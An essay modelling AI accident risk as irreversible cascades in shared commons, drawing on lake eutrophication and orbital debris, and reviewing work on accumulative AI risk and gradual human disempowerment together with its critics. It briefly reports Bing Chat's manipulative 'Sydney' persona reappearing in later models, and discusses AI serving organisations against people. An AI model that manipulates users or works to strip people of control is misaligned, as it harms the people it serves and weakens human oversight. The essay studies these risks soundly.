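# Irreversible cascades that degrade a shared environment as a model for AI accident risk

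## How a shared environment can pass a point of no return

In an irreversible cascade, each failure triggers others, and the resulting damage outlasts its cause. This pattern occurs in lakes that turn from clear to murky and in orbits where debris from shattered satellites shatters others. It can also model one kind of AI accident, in which the damage is to something many people depend on, such as the text on the web, public stores of knowledge, or the material developers use to train new AI models.

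Most software accidents stay local. A company finds the fault, withdraws the product, compensates the people it harmed and releases a corrected version. These steps may not repair damage to a shared environment, because nobody owns the environment and it may keep deteriorating after the original fault is gone.

"Accident" here means harm that nobody intended, whether it comes from a single mishap or builds up from many individually reasonable acts. For example, a farmer spreads fertiliser to grow a better crop, and the little that washes off one field makes no visible difference to the lake downstream, but runoff from a few hundred farms can turn the lake green.

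### Commons, stocks and loops

A commons is a resource that many people use and none controls, so each user bears only part of the damage they cause. Its stock is the quantity that measures its condition, such as phosphorus in a lake, debris in an orbit, or usable human writing on the web. Stocks build up from flows, and a small, steady flow can produce a large stock while nobody is monitoring it.

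In a self-reinforcing loop, damage causes more damage. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes several such loops. Murky water keeps light from the bottom, so plants cannot grow there. Without plants to protect the sediment, waves and foraging fish stir it up and make the water murkier. Plants also shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, so when the plants are gone, fish eat the zooplankton and the algae bloom. In a clear lake, plants help keep the water clear by holding the sediment down and taking up nutrients. A clear lake can therefore take in pollution for years with little visible change, but once it turns murky, it can stay that way through years of cleanup.

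Loops of this kind can create a threshold, or tipping point, which is a level of pressure beyond which the system's own dynamics move it to a different state. They can also create hysteresis, which means the change reverses only after pressure falls well below the level that caused it.

Damage is strictly irreversible if it remains even after all pressure has stopped, and practically irreversible if undoing it would cost too much or take too long. Damage to the ozone layer is reversible in the strict sense. But although governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer, *The Kessler Syndrome* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) puts its return to 1980 levels between 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Most people who were adults in 1987 will not live to see a full recovery, so for them the damage is practically irreversible.

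### A lake in one equation

Phosphorus from fertiliser and sewage feeds algae, and algae make the water murky. Some of the phosphorus settles in the sediment, and a murky lake releases it again. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use an equation from lake ecology that captures all of this in three terms:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and dx/dt is its rate of change. The inflow from farms and sewers is a. The lake loses phosphorus through outflow and settling at the rate bx, so b measures how well it cleans itself. The last term is the self-reinforcing loop, in which phosphorus is recycled from the sediment into the water. This recycling is negligible in clear water, climbs steeply as x grows, and levels off at 1. The units of x are set so that recycling runs at half its maximum when x = 1.

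The lake is in balance when gains equal losses, which means

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²)

If the right-hand side always rises with x, every inflow has exactly one matching level of phosphorus. Its slope is b − 2x/(1 + x²)², and the fraction is largest at x ≈ 0.58, where it equals 3√3/8, or about 0.65. The right-hand side therefore always rises if b is above about 0.65, but falls over some range of x if b is below that. There is a second threshold at b = 0.5.

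When b is above 0.65, phosphorus changes smoothly and reversibly with inflow, though the change can still be steep. At b = 0.7, an inflow of 0.142 holds phosphorus at 0.4 and an inflow of 0.170 holds it at 0.8, so a fifth more pollution doubles the phosphorus. If the farmers cut the inflow back to 0.142, phosphorus returns to 0.4.

With b between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake has hysteresis. If b = 0.6 and the inflow is 0.1, for example, the equation balances at x = 1/3, x = 1/2 and x = 1. The middle level is a threshold: a lake slightly below it clears until it reaches 1/3, and a lake slightly above it gets murkier until it reaches 1. The same inflow can therefore sustain either a clearer or a murkier lake, and one storm that washes in enough phosphorus can push the clearer lake past the threshold.

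Suppose instead that there is no storm and the inflow rises slowly, bringing phosphorus up to about 0.41. When the inflow passes about 0.102, the clear state no longer exists, and phosphorus climbs to about 1.02 without any further increase in inflow. Lowering the inflow to 0.102, or even 0.095, does not restore the clear state. The lake flips back only when the inflow falls below about 0.090, and phosphorus then drops from 0.79 to 0.24.

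With b below 0.5, the flip is strictly irreversible. At b = 0.4, the lake turns murky when the inflow passes about 0.042, and phosphorus climbs to about 2.2. If every farm and sewer then stops discharging, phosphorus falls to 2.0 and stays there, because at that level the lake loses 0.8 units of phosphorus per unit of time and the sediment returns the same amount.

Even this result covers only changes to the inflow. Mäler and colleagues note that a change in b can still rescue a trapped lake, for instance if managers alter the fauna by releasing a certain type of fish. A claim that damage is irreversible is therefore incomplete without specifying which remedies would fail.

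To model a commons, the three economists suppose that several communities share a lake with b = 0.6. Each community gains the logarithm of its own discharge and loses x² from the phosphorus in the whole lake. If they decide together, they choose a total inflow of 0.1 and a clear lake at x = 0.33, only 2 per cent short of the flip. If two communities decide separately, there are two outcomes in which neither can do better by changing only its own discharge. In one, the inflow is 0.1012 and the lake stays clear, but it is even closer to the flip. In the other, the inflow is 0.2108, the lake is murky at x = 1.51, and both communities are much worse off. To make the lake clear again, they must cut the total inflow by more than half, to below 0.090, before they can return to 0.1. The communities can therefore ruin the lake by accident, in the sense that neither makes a mistake given what the other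 is doing.

The economists also assume that everyone knows b. Real managers do not, because estimates vary considerably between lakes, and without it they cannot calculate the point at which a lake will flip. This uncertainty gives a value to staying well clear of that point, which economists call option value. It is also why ecologists look for early-warning signals, such as slower recovery from small shocks.

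Some real lakes appear to fit the equation closely. Jacqui Meyers, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a new treatment plant cut outside sources of phosphorus by 80 per cent in 1973. The lake was still starved of oxygen in 1981 because its sediment kept releasing phosphorus. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) simulates a slower store, the upland soils that phosphorus passes through on its way from farms to the water. Over-enriched soil can keep leaking phosphorus long after farmers change their practices. Recovery may take a thousand years, which would make the damage irreversible in practice. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports Carpenter's conclusion that such a lake will not recover without substantial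 changes in how people manage the soil.

Yet reviews of the evidence give much less support for such shifts than the textbook cases do. Capon (2015) reviewed published studies and found little empirical evidence of shifts between alternative stable states, with some exceptions among shallow lakes in temperate climates. Even for shallow lakes, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, found that two stable states explain little of the long-term record of chlorophyll, the pigment ecologists use to measure algae. The equation proves that a few ordinary mechanisms are enough to produce a point of no return, but it gives no reason to presume that a particular lake has one, let alone a commons of another kind.

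### Debris that breeds debris

Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometres, is a commons too. Nomura (2023) describes it as particularly crowded with debris: spent rocket stages, dead satellites and pieces of both. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais argued in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978) that colliding satellites would throw off fragments, each of which would raise the chance of further collisions, until a belt of debris surrounded the Earth. A colleague called this the "Kessler syndrome", and the name caught on.

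If each object in orbit has some chance of exploding, doubling the number of objects doubles the rate of explosions, but it quadruples the rate of collisions because each collision involves two objects. *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009) gives an expected rate of 0.013 catastrophic collisions a year for the 3,866 catalogued objects in the original paper, and roughly ten times that, or one every eight years, for about 13,000 objects. The first clear example came a month before Kessler wrote this, on 10 February 2009, when an active satellite, Iridium 33, and a dead one, Cosmos 2251, collided at 11.6 kilometres per second and were both destroyed.

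The threshold depends on how fast debris is removed as well as on scaling. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere pulls fragments down until they burn up, so a cascade depends on whether fragments hit new targets faster than they fall. This balance can be described with a reproduction number, which in the study of epidemics is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Spread grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In orbit, a case is one satellite that breaks up.

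In April 2025 Lewis and Kessler published *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, which gives a formula that amounts to a reproduction number for satellite breakups, the average number of further breakups each one causes. They estimated from the wreckage of six satellites, four in orbit and two in laboratories, that one catastrophic breakup yields about 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. The reproduction number stays below 1 only if each of those fragments has, on average, less than a 1 in 112 chance of destroying a satellite before drag removes it. That chance rises with the number and size of satellites. It also rises with altitude, because thinner air leaves fragments in orbit for longer.

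A collision can lead to many further breakups even when each breakup causes, on average, fewer than one more. A collision between two intact objects breaks up both. If each breakup causes an average of 0.5 more, the collision eventually leads to four breakups, counting the first two. At 0.9, it leads to twenty. The number of fragments can then rise to a higher plateau, a condition the paper calls "unstable". It uses "runaway" only for growth without limit. The paper estimates that the objects in orbit in March 2025 exceeded the unstable threshold at altitudes from about 420 to 1,000 kilometres, and were at or above the runaway threshold from about 520 to 1,000 kilometres.

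That calculation was probably too pessimistic, as Lewis (2026) acknowledges in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, because it treated satellites as unable to steer. Many of those in orbit belong to SpaceX's Starlink network and routinely dodge collisions. Lewis then recalculated for 16 satellite networks, or constellations, that companies have planned or launched, assuming an otherwise empty sky and perfectly reliable steering that removes 99 per cent of the collision risk. This raised the thresholds considerably, but six of the 16 may still pass the runaway threshold and three more the unstable one. A planned network of 528 satellites exceeds its limit while one of 15,000 does not, because the limit depends on orbit, satellite size and manoeuvrability.

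The cascade Kessler described takes much longer than days or months, though films show it happening in an afternoon. Low orbit is enormous and catastrophic collisions are rare, so each generation of fragments may take years to produce the next. *The Kessler Syndrome*, a follow-up paper Kessler wrote with Johnson and other NASA scientists, put the expected rate at about 0.14 debris-producing collisions a year in 2009, or one every seven years. It adds that a rapid and badly planned expansion could speed up the cascade considerably. In the European Space Agency's simulations of the next 200 years (ESA, 2026), collision rates rise exponentially if launches, explosions and disposal continue as at present, and debris in low orbit is likely to increase even if nobody launches anything after 2025.

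This comes close to strict irreversibility because the damage keeps growing after the pressure stops, but atmospheric drag eventually reverses the growth. The runaway result holds only while operators keep replacing the satellites they lose. Between 900 and 1,000 kilometres, Kessler and colleagues counted about 500 intact objects against a runaway threshold of about 400, and without replacements, drag and collisions would slowly bring the number below that threshold. They also calculated that spacecraft could hold the number of catalogued objects steady by retrieving five well-chosen objects a year, as long as 90 per cent of new satellites and rocket stages left orbit on time. The five-a-year figure predates the large satellite constellations and would presumably be higher now.

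Most rockets could still reach space after a cascade of debris collisions. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, estimates that about one launch in two million now ends in a fatal collision with debris. A rocket crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. Even if debris were 500,000 times as dangerous as today, an extreme assumption, about 78 per cent of launches would get through, so each successful launch would cost about 28 per cent more. The greater loss would be satellites, which could become prohibitively expensive to run in the busiest orbits. Losing them would mean losing weather monitoring and much of the imagery that governments use to verify arms-control agreements.

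### Speed, thresholds and irreversibility are separate properties

Discussions of runaway damage tend to conflate three properties: the damage grows quickly, the system changes state when pressure reaches some level (a threshold), and the damage cannot be undone (irreversibility). Each can occur without the others.

In the lake with b = 0.7, phosphorus doubled when pollution rose by a fifth, but the lake crossed no threshold and the change could be reversed without difficulty. Debris in orbit can also surge without crossing a threshold. More than 3,000 new fragments were catalogued in 2024, mostly after propulsion systems broke up, and ESA finds that breakups other than collisions are still the main source of debris. These breakups add to the hazard, but they do not push an orbit past its threshold, which depends on the number of intact objects and not on the fragments already there. The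 added fragments only make debris reach the level implied by that number sooner.

Crossing a threshold does not always cause fast or permanent change. The region around 1,400 kilometres was above the runaway limit in the 1999 catalogue, but its debris grows much more slowly than the debris below 1,000 kilometres. The lake with b = 0.6 has a sharp threshold but recovers fully once the inflow is low enough.

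Damage can also be permanent for practical purposes without crossing a threshold. In 2007 China destroyed its own weather satellite Fengyun-1C at an altitude of 860 kilometres. Many of the fragments will stay in orbit for decades or centuries, and would do so even if nothing else were up there. Similarly, if a library burns its only copies one at a time, each loss is permanent, but later losses are no worse than the first.

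A system can be days away from a likely accident if control is lost, yet still be far from a self-sustaining cascade. Sarah Thiele and colleagues devised the CRASH Clock, which estimates how long it would take for a catastrophic collision to become likely if satellites lost the ability to dodge. DSHR's Blog gives the figure as 5.5 days, down from 164 in 2018. Thiele said in an interview quoted by TechSpot that the clock measures how much depends on uninterrupted control and is not a countdown to the Kessler syndrome, though many readers took it as one.

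### Four questions for each case

The lake and the orbit suggest what to establish before applying the model to AI. The same four questions go to every candidate.

1. **Is there a shared stock?** There must be a quantity that someone could in principle measure, and it must belong to a commons. An error that stays inside one company's systems may be serious, but it is an ordinary accident.
2. **Does the damage feed itself?** Where damage comes in countable cases, the test is whether the reproduction number exceeds 1. Elsewhere it takes an identifiable mechanism that does the work of the lake's sediment. A large harm with a steady outside cause does not qualify.
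3. **Is there a threshold?** A steep curve is not enough. Good evidence would be two different states under the same pressure, or a reproduction number that crosses 1 as conditions change.
4. **Can the damage be undone?** The answer has to say by what means, at what cost and over what time, and whether removing the pressure would be enough. A lake that stays murky at zero inflow may still recover if someone adds the right fish.

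## The view that small AI harms can add up to an irreversible collapse

Two papers set out in detail how AI could do irreversible damage to a whole society. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that familiar harms, such as disinformation and job losses, could together bring down civilisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state simply because these no longer depend on human participation. Both papers are about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or declines and never recovers, so they have to show that the damage would be permanent as well as severe.

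### Many harms and one trigger

Most accounts of AI catastrophe imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis, the catastrophe builds up in steps:

1. Various AI systems do moderate harm in different parts of society.
2. The harms spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and make one another worse.
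3. Society loses resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability.
4. A modest shock sets off a cascade of failures.
5. Society collapses and cannot recover.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the richest 0.1 per cent hold more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already weakened, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to help restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack is deliberate, but it leads to collapse because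 society had already been weakened in ways nobody intended.

Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of small AI harms to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly coming to the boil. In that comparison, only the temperature changes, and the boiling point stays fixed. Her systems analysis, which studies how linked parts behave together, also includes interactions between harms. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.

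The shock needed to cause a collapse also gets smaller as resilience falls. In the lake equation with b = 0.6 and an inflow just above 0.090, a storm has to add about 0.55 units of phosphorus to tip a clear lake into the murky state. At an inflow of 0.1, about 0.17 units are enough, and at 0.102 almost any storm is enough. Over the same range of inflows, phosphorus in the clear lake rises only from 0.24 to about 0.41. An investigator who studied only the last storm would attribute the collapse to the weather and miss the loss of resilience.

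### Losing influence by becoming unnecessary

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a trigger or a visible collapse. They start from the observation that large institutions serve people tolerably well. They argue that this is partly because people control institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions cannot run without people.

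Firms need workers, and wages turn workers into customers whom firms want to please. When the paper appeared, labour's share of US output had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 per cent of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and the paper cites them as a preview of what happens when this dependence weakens. Culture needs people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI does the work, staffs the security forces, and produces and spreads ideas, all these constraints weaken, even if everyone still has a vote.

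Several feedback loops could speed up the loss. When firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning it, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation more attractive. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Some remedies could also backfire. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would keep people out of poverty but leave them dependent on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

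In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say in what the economy or the government does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper calls the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because people also lose the means of reversing it. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt has a better chance if soldiers might refuse to fire. Automated security forces could also detect and stop unrest before it grew.

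Human influence might well recover if people could halt the replacement of human work, so this loss is not strictly irreversible, unlike the flip in the lake with b = 0.4. On this view, though, by then nobody who wanted to halt it would have the power to do so. That would make the loss irreversible in practice, and it could last just as long as a strictly irreversible one.

### Can anyone measure what is being lost?

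The shared resource is human influence in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and the resilience of society's linked institutions in Kasirzadeh's. Both work like a commons. A firm that automates a department, for example, keeps all the savings but bears only a small part of the resulting loss in workers' bargaining power.

Neither stock has an agreed unit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that people still create. These are measurable, but it is unclear how to add them up, or whether a fall in one could offset a rise in another. Resilience is harder to measure. In the lake, it is the distance between the current phosphorus level and the threshold at which the lake flips, so measuring it directly requires knowing that threshold.

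### Why AI might be prone to cascades

Some reasons for expecting this pattern apply to AI in general. One is that anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, whereas human expertise takes years of training. Similarly, if a misleading web page costs almost nothing to produce, it is worth publishing even when hardly anyone reads it, so effort no longer limits how much harmful output enters the commons. This increases the amount of harmful output but does not create a feedback loop.

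Another reason is that many products may rely on a few models. Kasirzadeh imagines corrupted data spreading through shared training pipelines, and a handful of conglomerates controlling most AI capabilities. A fault in a widely used model could then appear in thousands of products on the same day. Although these failures are not yet a cascade, because no product's failure has caused another's, they can remove the backups that would have stopped one. If a hospital uses one AI system to check another and both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors.

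AI output can also return as input, which is the closest parallel to the recycling in the lake. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. They consider the harm small, and developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent the behaviour. The example makes it plausible that output can return as input, but it does not establish that the behaviour spreads on its own, which would require a reproduction number above 1.

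Finally, there may be nobody to blame. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no person or AI system needs to plan the outcome, because each firm, state and consumer only follows local incentives, and those who hold back lose ground to those who don't. Compensation claims usually require showing that a particular party's act caused a particular loss, so the threat of a lawsuit will deter few decisions that each do only a tiny fraction of the damage.

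### From accumulation to permanence

Harms can accumulate without reaching a threshold. If the lake's sediment released no phosphorus, the equation would be dx/dt = a − bx. Phosphorus would still build up, but it would level off at a/b, in proportion to the inflow, and drain away once the inflow stopped. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, includes accumulative risk under the name "gradual loss of control" and labels it non-linear. Yet it describes a simple chain in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. That would be a disaster, but nothing in the chain makes each round of job losses cause the next, so it gives no reason to expect a threshold.

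Kasirzadeh does argue that there are feedback loops, and some of her examples are plausible, such as automated trading systems that react to one another and amplify a fall in prices. But a loop creates a threshold only if it is strong enough. The lake with b = 0.7 recycles phosphorus and still has no threshold. She relies on research in other fields, including ecology and climate science, to argue that thresholds exist, and she leaves where they might lie for AI harms beyond the scope of her paper. She also says that researchers have yet to develop and validate models of how the feedbacks change and interact. She therefore assumes a threshold and explains what could drive a society towards it.

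The weakest step in her argument is the claim that a collapse could be permanent. She addresses it in reply to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good argument that a collapse could be global, and a global collapse might be harder to recover from because no unaffected region would be left to send help. But it does not follow that recovery would be impossible, and the pandemic is an example of rapid spread, not of permanent damage.

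Kulveit and colleagues explain why people's loss of power would be hard to undo, but they list the location of any tipping points as an open research question. Their argument doesn't require a sudden flip like those seen in lakes, since a steady decline could also leave people powerless. It does require the decline to continue past the point where people could still reverse it by voting or bargaining. The paper gives reasons to fear this, chiefly competition and the lobbying loop, but it doesn't estimate how strong those forces are compared with the resistance they would meet.

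### Replies from critics

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) bases its critique of both papers on that resistance. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the papers include only feedback that reinforces the danger and treat the public as onlookers. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform slide into collapse less likely.

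The complaint about feedback is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh explicitly refers to negative feedback that could contain an escalating process, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, though they expect automated security forces to suppress it. Conflict also doesn't always stabilise a society, and in Kasirzadeh's story the riots are part of the collapse. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Still, he identifies a real gap, because a model that leaves out the forces of recovery will produce a point of no return too easily.

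*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, disputes the economic argument. It argues that even if wages disappear, some people will still own the companies, land and computers and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The more likely result, according to the notes, is an extreme concentration of power in a small group of people. Total disempowerment would require misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want. With that problem solved, the disempowerment of everyone is, by the notes' estimate, about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

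They also suggest that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI, and that well-aligned systems might improve the alignment of their successors, which might then do the same for theirs. Their author nevertheless tries to make the strongest opposing case, in which people come to prefer flattering AI systems to truthful ones and so never hear the warnings. The author finds this case more convincing than expected.

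A similar objection came up in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Critics argued that if everyone had a capable AI system that faithfully represented their interests, it would warn them that they were losing control and help them prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, sides with the paper and knows of no good solution. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of his post was unsure whether *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would get such a system or that having one would be enough.

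Replies by co-authors in the LessWrong discussion support both doubts. One co-author pointed out that organisations, more than individuals, develop and deploy AI, and that a system loyal to an organisation may serve its growth at people's expense. The critic answered that shareholders, directors and officials were unlikely to let their own organisations strip them of power, and that self-interest alone would lead them to ask for advice in time. In another reply, a co-author accepted that aligned AI might be enough, but only if people could easily avoid a race to the bottom. If coordination were hard, they might enter the race knowingly. The same co-author conceded that the paper should perhaps have covered deliberate power grabs by people.

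The example of two communities sharing a lake supports this view's argument about coordination. Both communities know exactly how the lake works and can still ruin it, so a perfectly truthful adviser could tell them nothing new. They need an agreement to cut their discharges together, and the critics' case depends on AI making such agreements easier to reach and enforce.

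## The views that the damage is repairable, gradual or beside the point

Damage to a shared environment may matter less than the cascade view suggests. People may repair it, as they have repaired much of the damage from earlier technologies. The damage may grow in proportion to its cause, without a threshold. Or a single catastrophe, such as a takeover by an AI system, may be so much worse that slow damage matters little by comparison.

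### Institutions adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the damage is repairable in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. Researchers may invent a new AI method quickly, but firms must then build products with it, and people must change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

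Delays like this leave time to find faults. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and the regulation that follows, to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

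They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of repair after a fast failure. Share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too quickly. A self-reinforcing loop need not do permanent damage if someone can add a way to slow or stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy proposal is that governments build resilience, meaning steps taken before harm occurs that limit the damage when it does. Examples include supporting a free press, funding research on risks and requiring companies to report failures. Resilience is also central to Kasirzadeh's argument, but she focuses on how AI harms wear it away. In the lake equation, building resilience amounts to raising b, the rate at which the lake cleans itself, instead of cutting the pollution a. Raising b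 from 0.6 to 0.7 would remove the threshold.

They list pollution of the information ecosystem, loss of social trust and concentration of power among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. They consider these slow harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples of adaptation, however, involve harms that someone can trace. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence after taking more risks than its rival Waymo, and it fell behind partly as a result. They acknowledge that social media has gone differently. Researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused, so companies face little penalty for causing them, and regulators have been slow to act. A commons is more like social media than like cars. Their argument that countries will not race to lower safety standards has a similar limit, because it depends on accidents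 mostly hurting the country that allowed them. This is roughly true of a crash, but not of text published on the web, which everyone shares.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their account of slow economic change but not their confidence about safety, because, he argues, AI models develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. Someone who fills a website with AI-written articles does not have to either.

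For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders catching up. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage. Software makers responded with safer browsers, faster repairs, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful and that the next one will not be smooth by default. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and suggest the reason is that resilience requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. They make a good case that repair is possible, but a weaker case that it will happen in time.

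In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the core of their thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not particular predictions. It would be hard to refute that thesis with any single disaster, so their optimism about repair has to be checked separately for each commons.

### Readers limit the harm from misinformation

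A more specific version of the argument concerns misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier address the fears that generative AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They find these fears overblown, chiefly because demand limits the effect of misinformation more than supply does. People who want false stories can already find more than they will ever read, and those who do not want them mostly ignore them, so making such stories easier to produce changes little.

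The 2024 elections were an early test, and many commentators had predicted that AI would distort them. After reviewing the evidence, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects did not occur and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more than AI.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, at least with the AI models of 2024. It is weaker evidence against deterioration over many years, and AI models have improved greatly since. Low demand also protects only people who choose what to read. A program that collects web pages to train an AI model may take in a page that nobody has ever wanted to open. AI-written falsehoods could therefore enter training data even if low demand keeps them from changing many votes.

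### Harm without a tipping point

Damage can also be serious and lasting without a threshold. Climate scientists have argued about this for years, because "tipping point" became a popular way to describe dangers such as the collapse of ice sheets. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object that the term groups together processes that work differently and implies a precision that the science cannot provide, though they do not deny the dangers themselves.

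The loss of a large ice sheet reinforces itself and is irreversible, but it is not abrupt by human standards. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, yet it seems to shrink in proportion to warming and could return if the planet cooled. The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries heat northwards, and one review put the threshold for its collapse between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming. There may be no single threshold, because in at least some climate models the circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others with identical emissions. Chance can decide the outcome in those models, much as a single storm can for the lake with b = 0.6.

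Kopp and colleagues think the term "tipping point" works even less well for societies. In the mid-twentieth century, the political scientist Morton Grodzins described American neighbourhoods that "tipped" from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white population reached a certain share, and the economist Thomas Schelling later modelled the process. Later evidence has cast doubt on this founding example. Social changes that look abrupt often have causes going back decades, and people continue to fight over them afterwards. Calling such a change a tipping point can make it seem inevitable when it is not. This criticism applies directly to claims about AI and shared knowledge, because both the damage and the response consist largely of what people decide to do. Ecologists disagree about how often thresholds occur even in nature.

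The practical objection is that talk of thresholds misdirects effort. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a limit on warming for several reasons, including the protection of vulnerable countries, but many people now take it for a physical boundary. If the world passes it and nothing dramatic happens, they may stop believing scientists. Others may conclude that it is too late to act. Kopp and colleagues prefer the message that every fraction of a degree matters. If AI damages a commons gradually, the equivalent message is that each reduction in the damage helps, however much has already occurred.

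They also doubt that tipping points frighten people into action. Governments tend to act after a visible crisis. Grist, an environmental news site, cites New York City's spending on climate defences after Hurricane Sandy and quotes Kopp as saying that nobody will ever announce the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

Evidence on how people respond to the idea of tipping points is limited. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (*Missing the (tipping) point*, 2024) surveyed Norwegians and found that only 13 per cent could give an example or a characteristic of a climate tipping point. Reading about tipping points raised concern slightly more than reading about climate change in general, but both effects were very small. This counts against the hope that the term will rouse the public, and gives little support to the fear that it will cause despair, which Kopp and colleagues present as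 a hypothesis for others to test.

Experiments with money at stake give more support to talking about thresholds. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, put 750 people into groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens to keep or pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached a threshold, group members kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, they lost 90 per cent of them. Earlier studies of similar games found that groups usually cooperate less when they are unsure exactly where the threshold lies. But one of those studies, which Hurlstone and colleagues cite, also found that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. If that holds outside the laboratory, it would be a mistake to drop all mention of a threshold that may well exist.

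### Replies from tipping-point researchers

Tim Lenton, whose 2008 paper did much to establish the idea of climate tipping points, told Grist that Kopp's paper misrepresents efforts to define them and could give readers the false impression that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the term helps people understand the risk.

Börner and Dijkstra (2026) reply more constructively in *To tip or not to tip*. They accept that existing definitions are muddled and propose defining a tipping event instead of a tipping point. In a tipping event, a system responds out of proportion to the pressure on it, a self-reinforcing loop drives that response, and the system then settles into a different pattern of behaviour.

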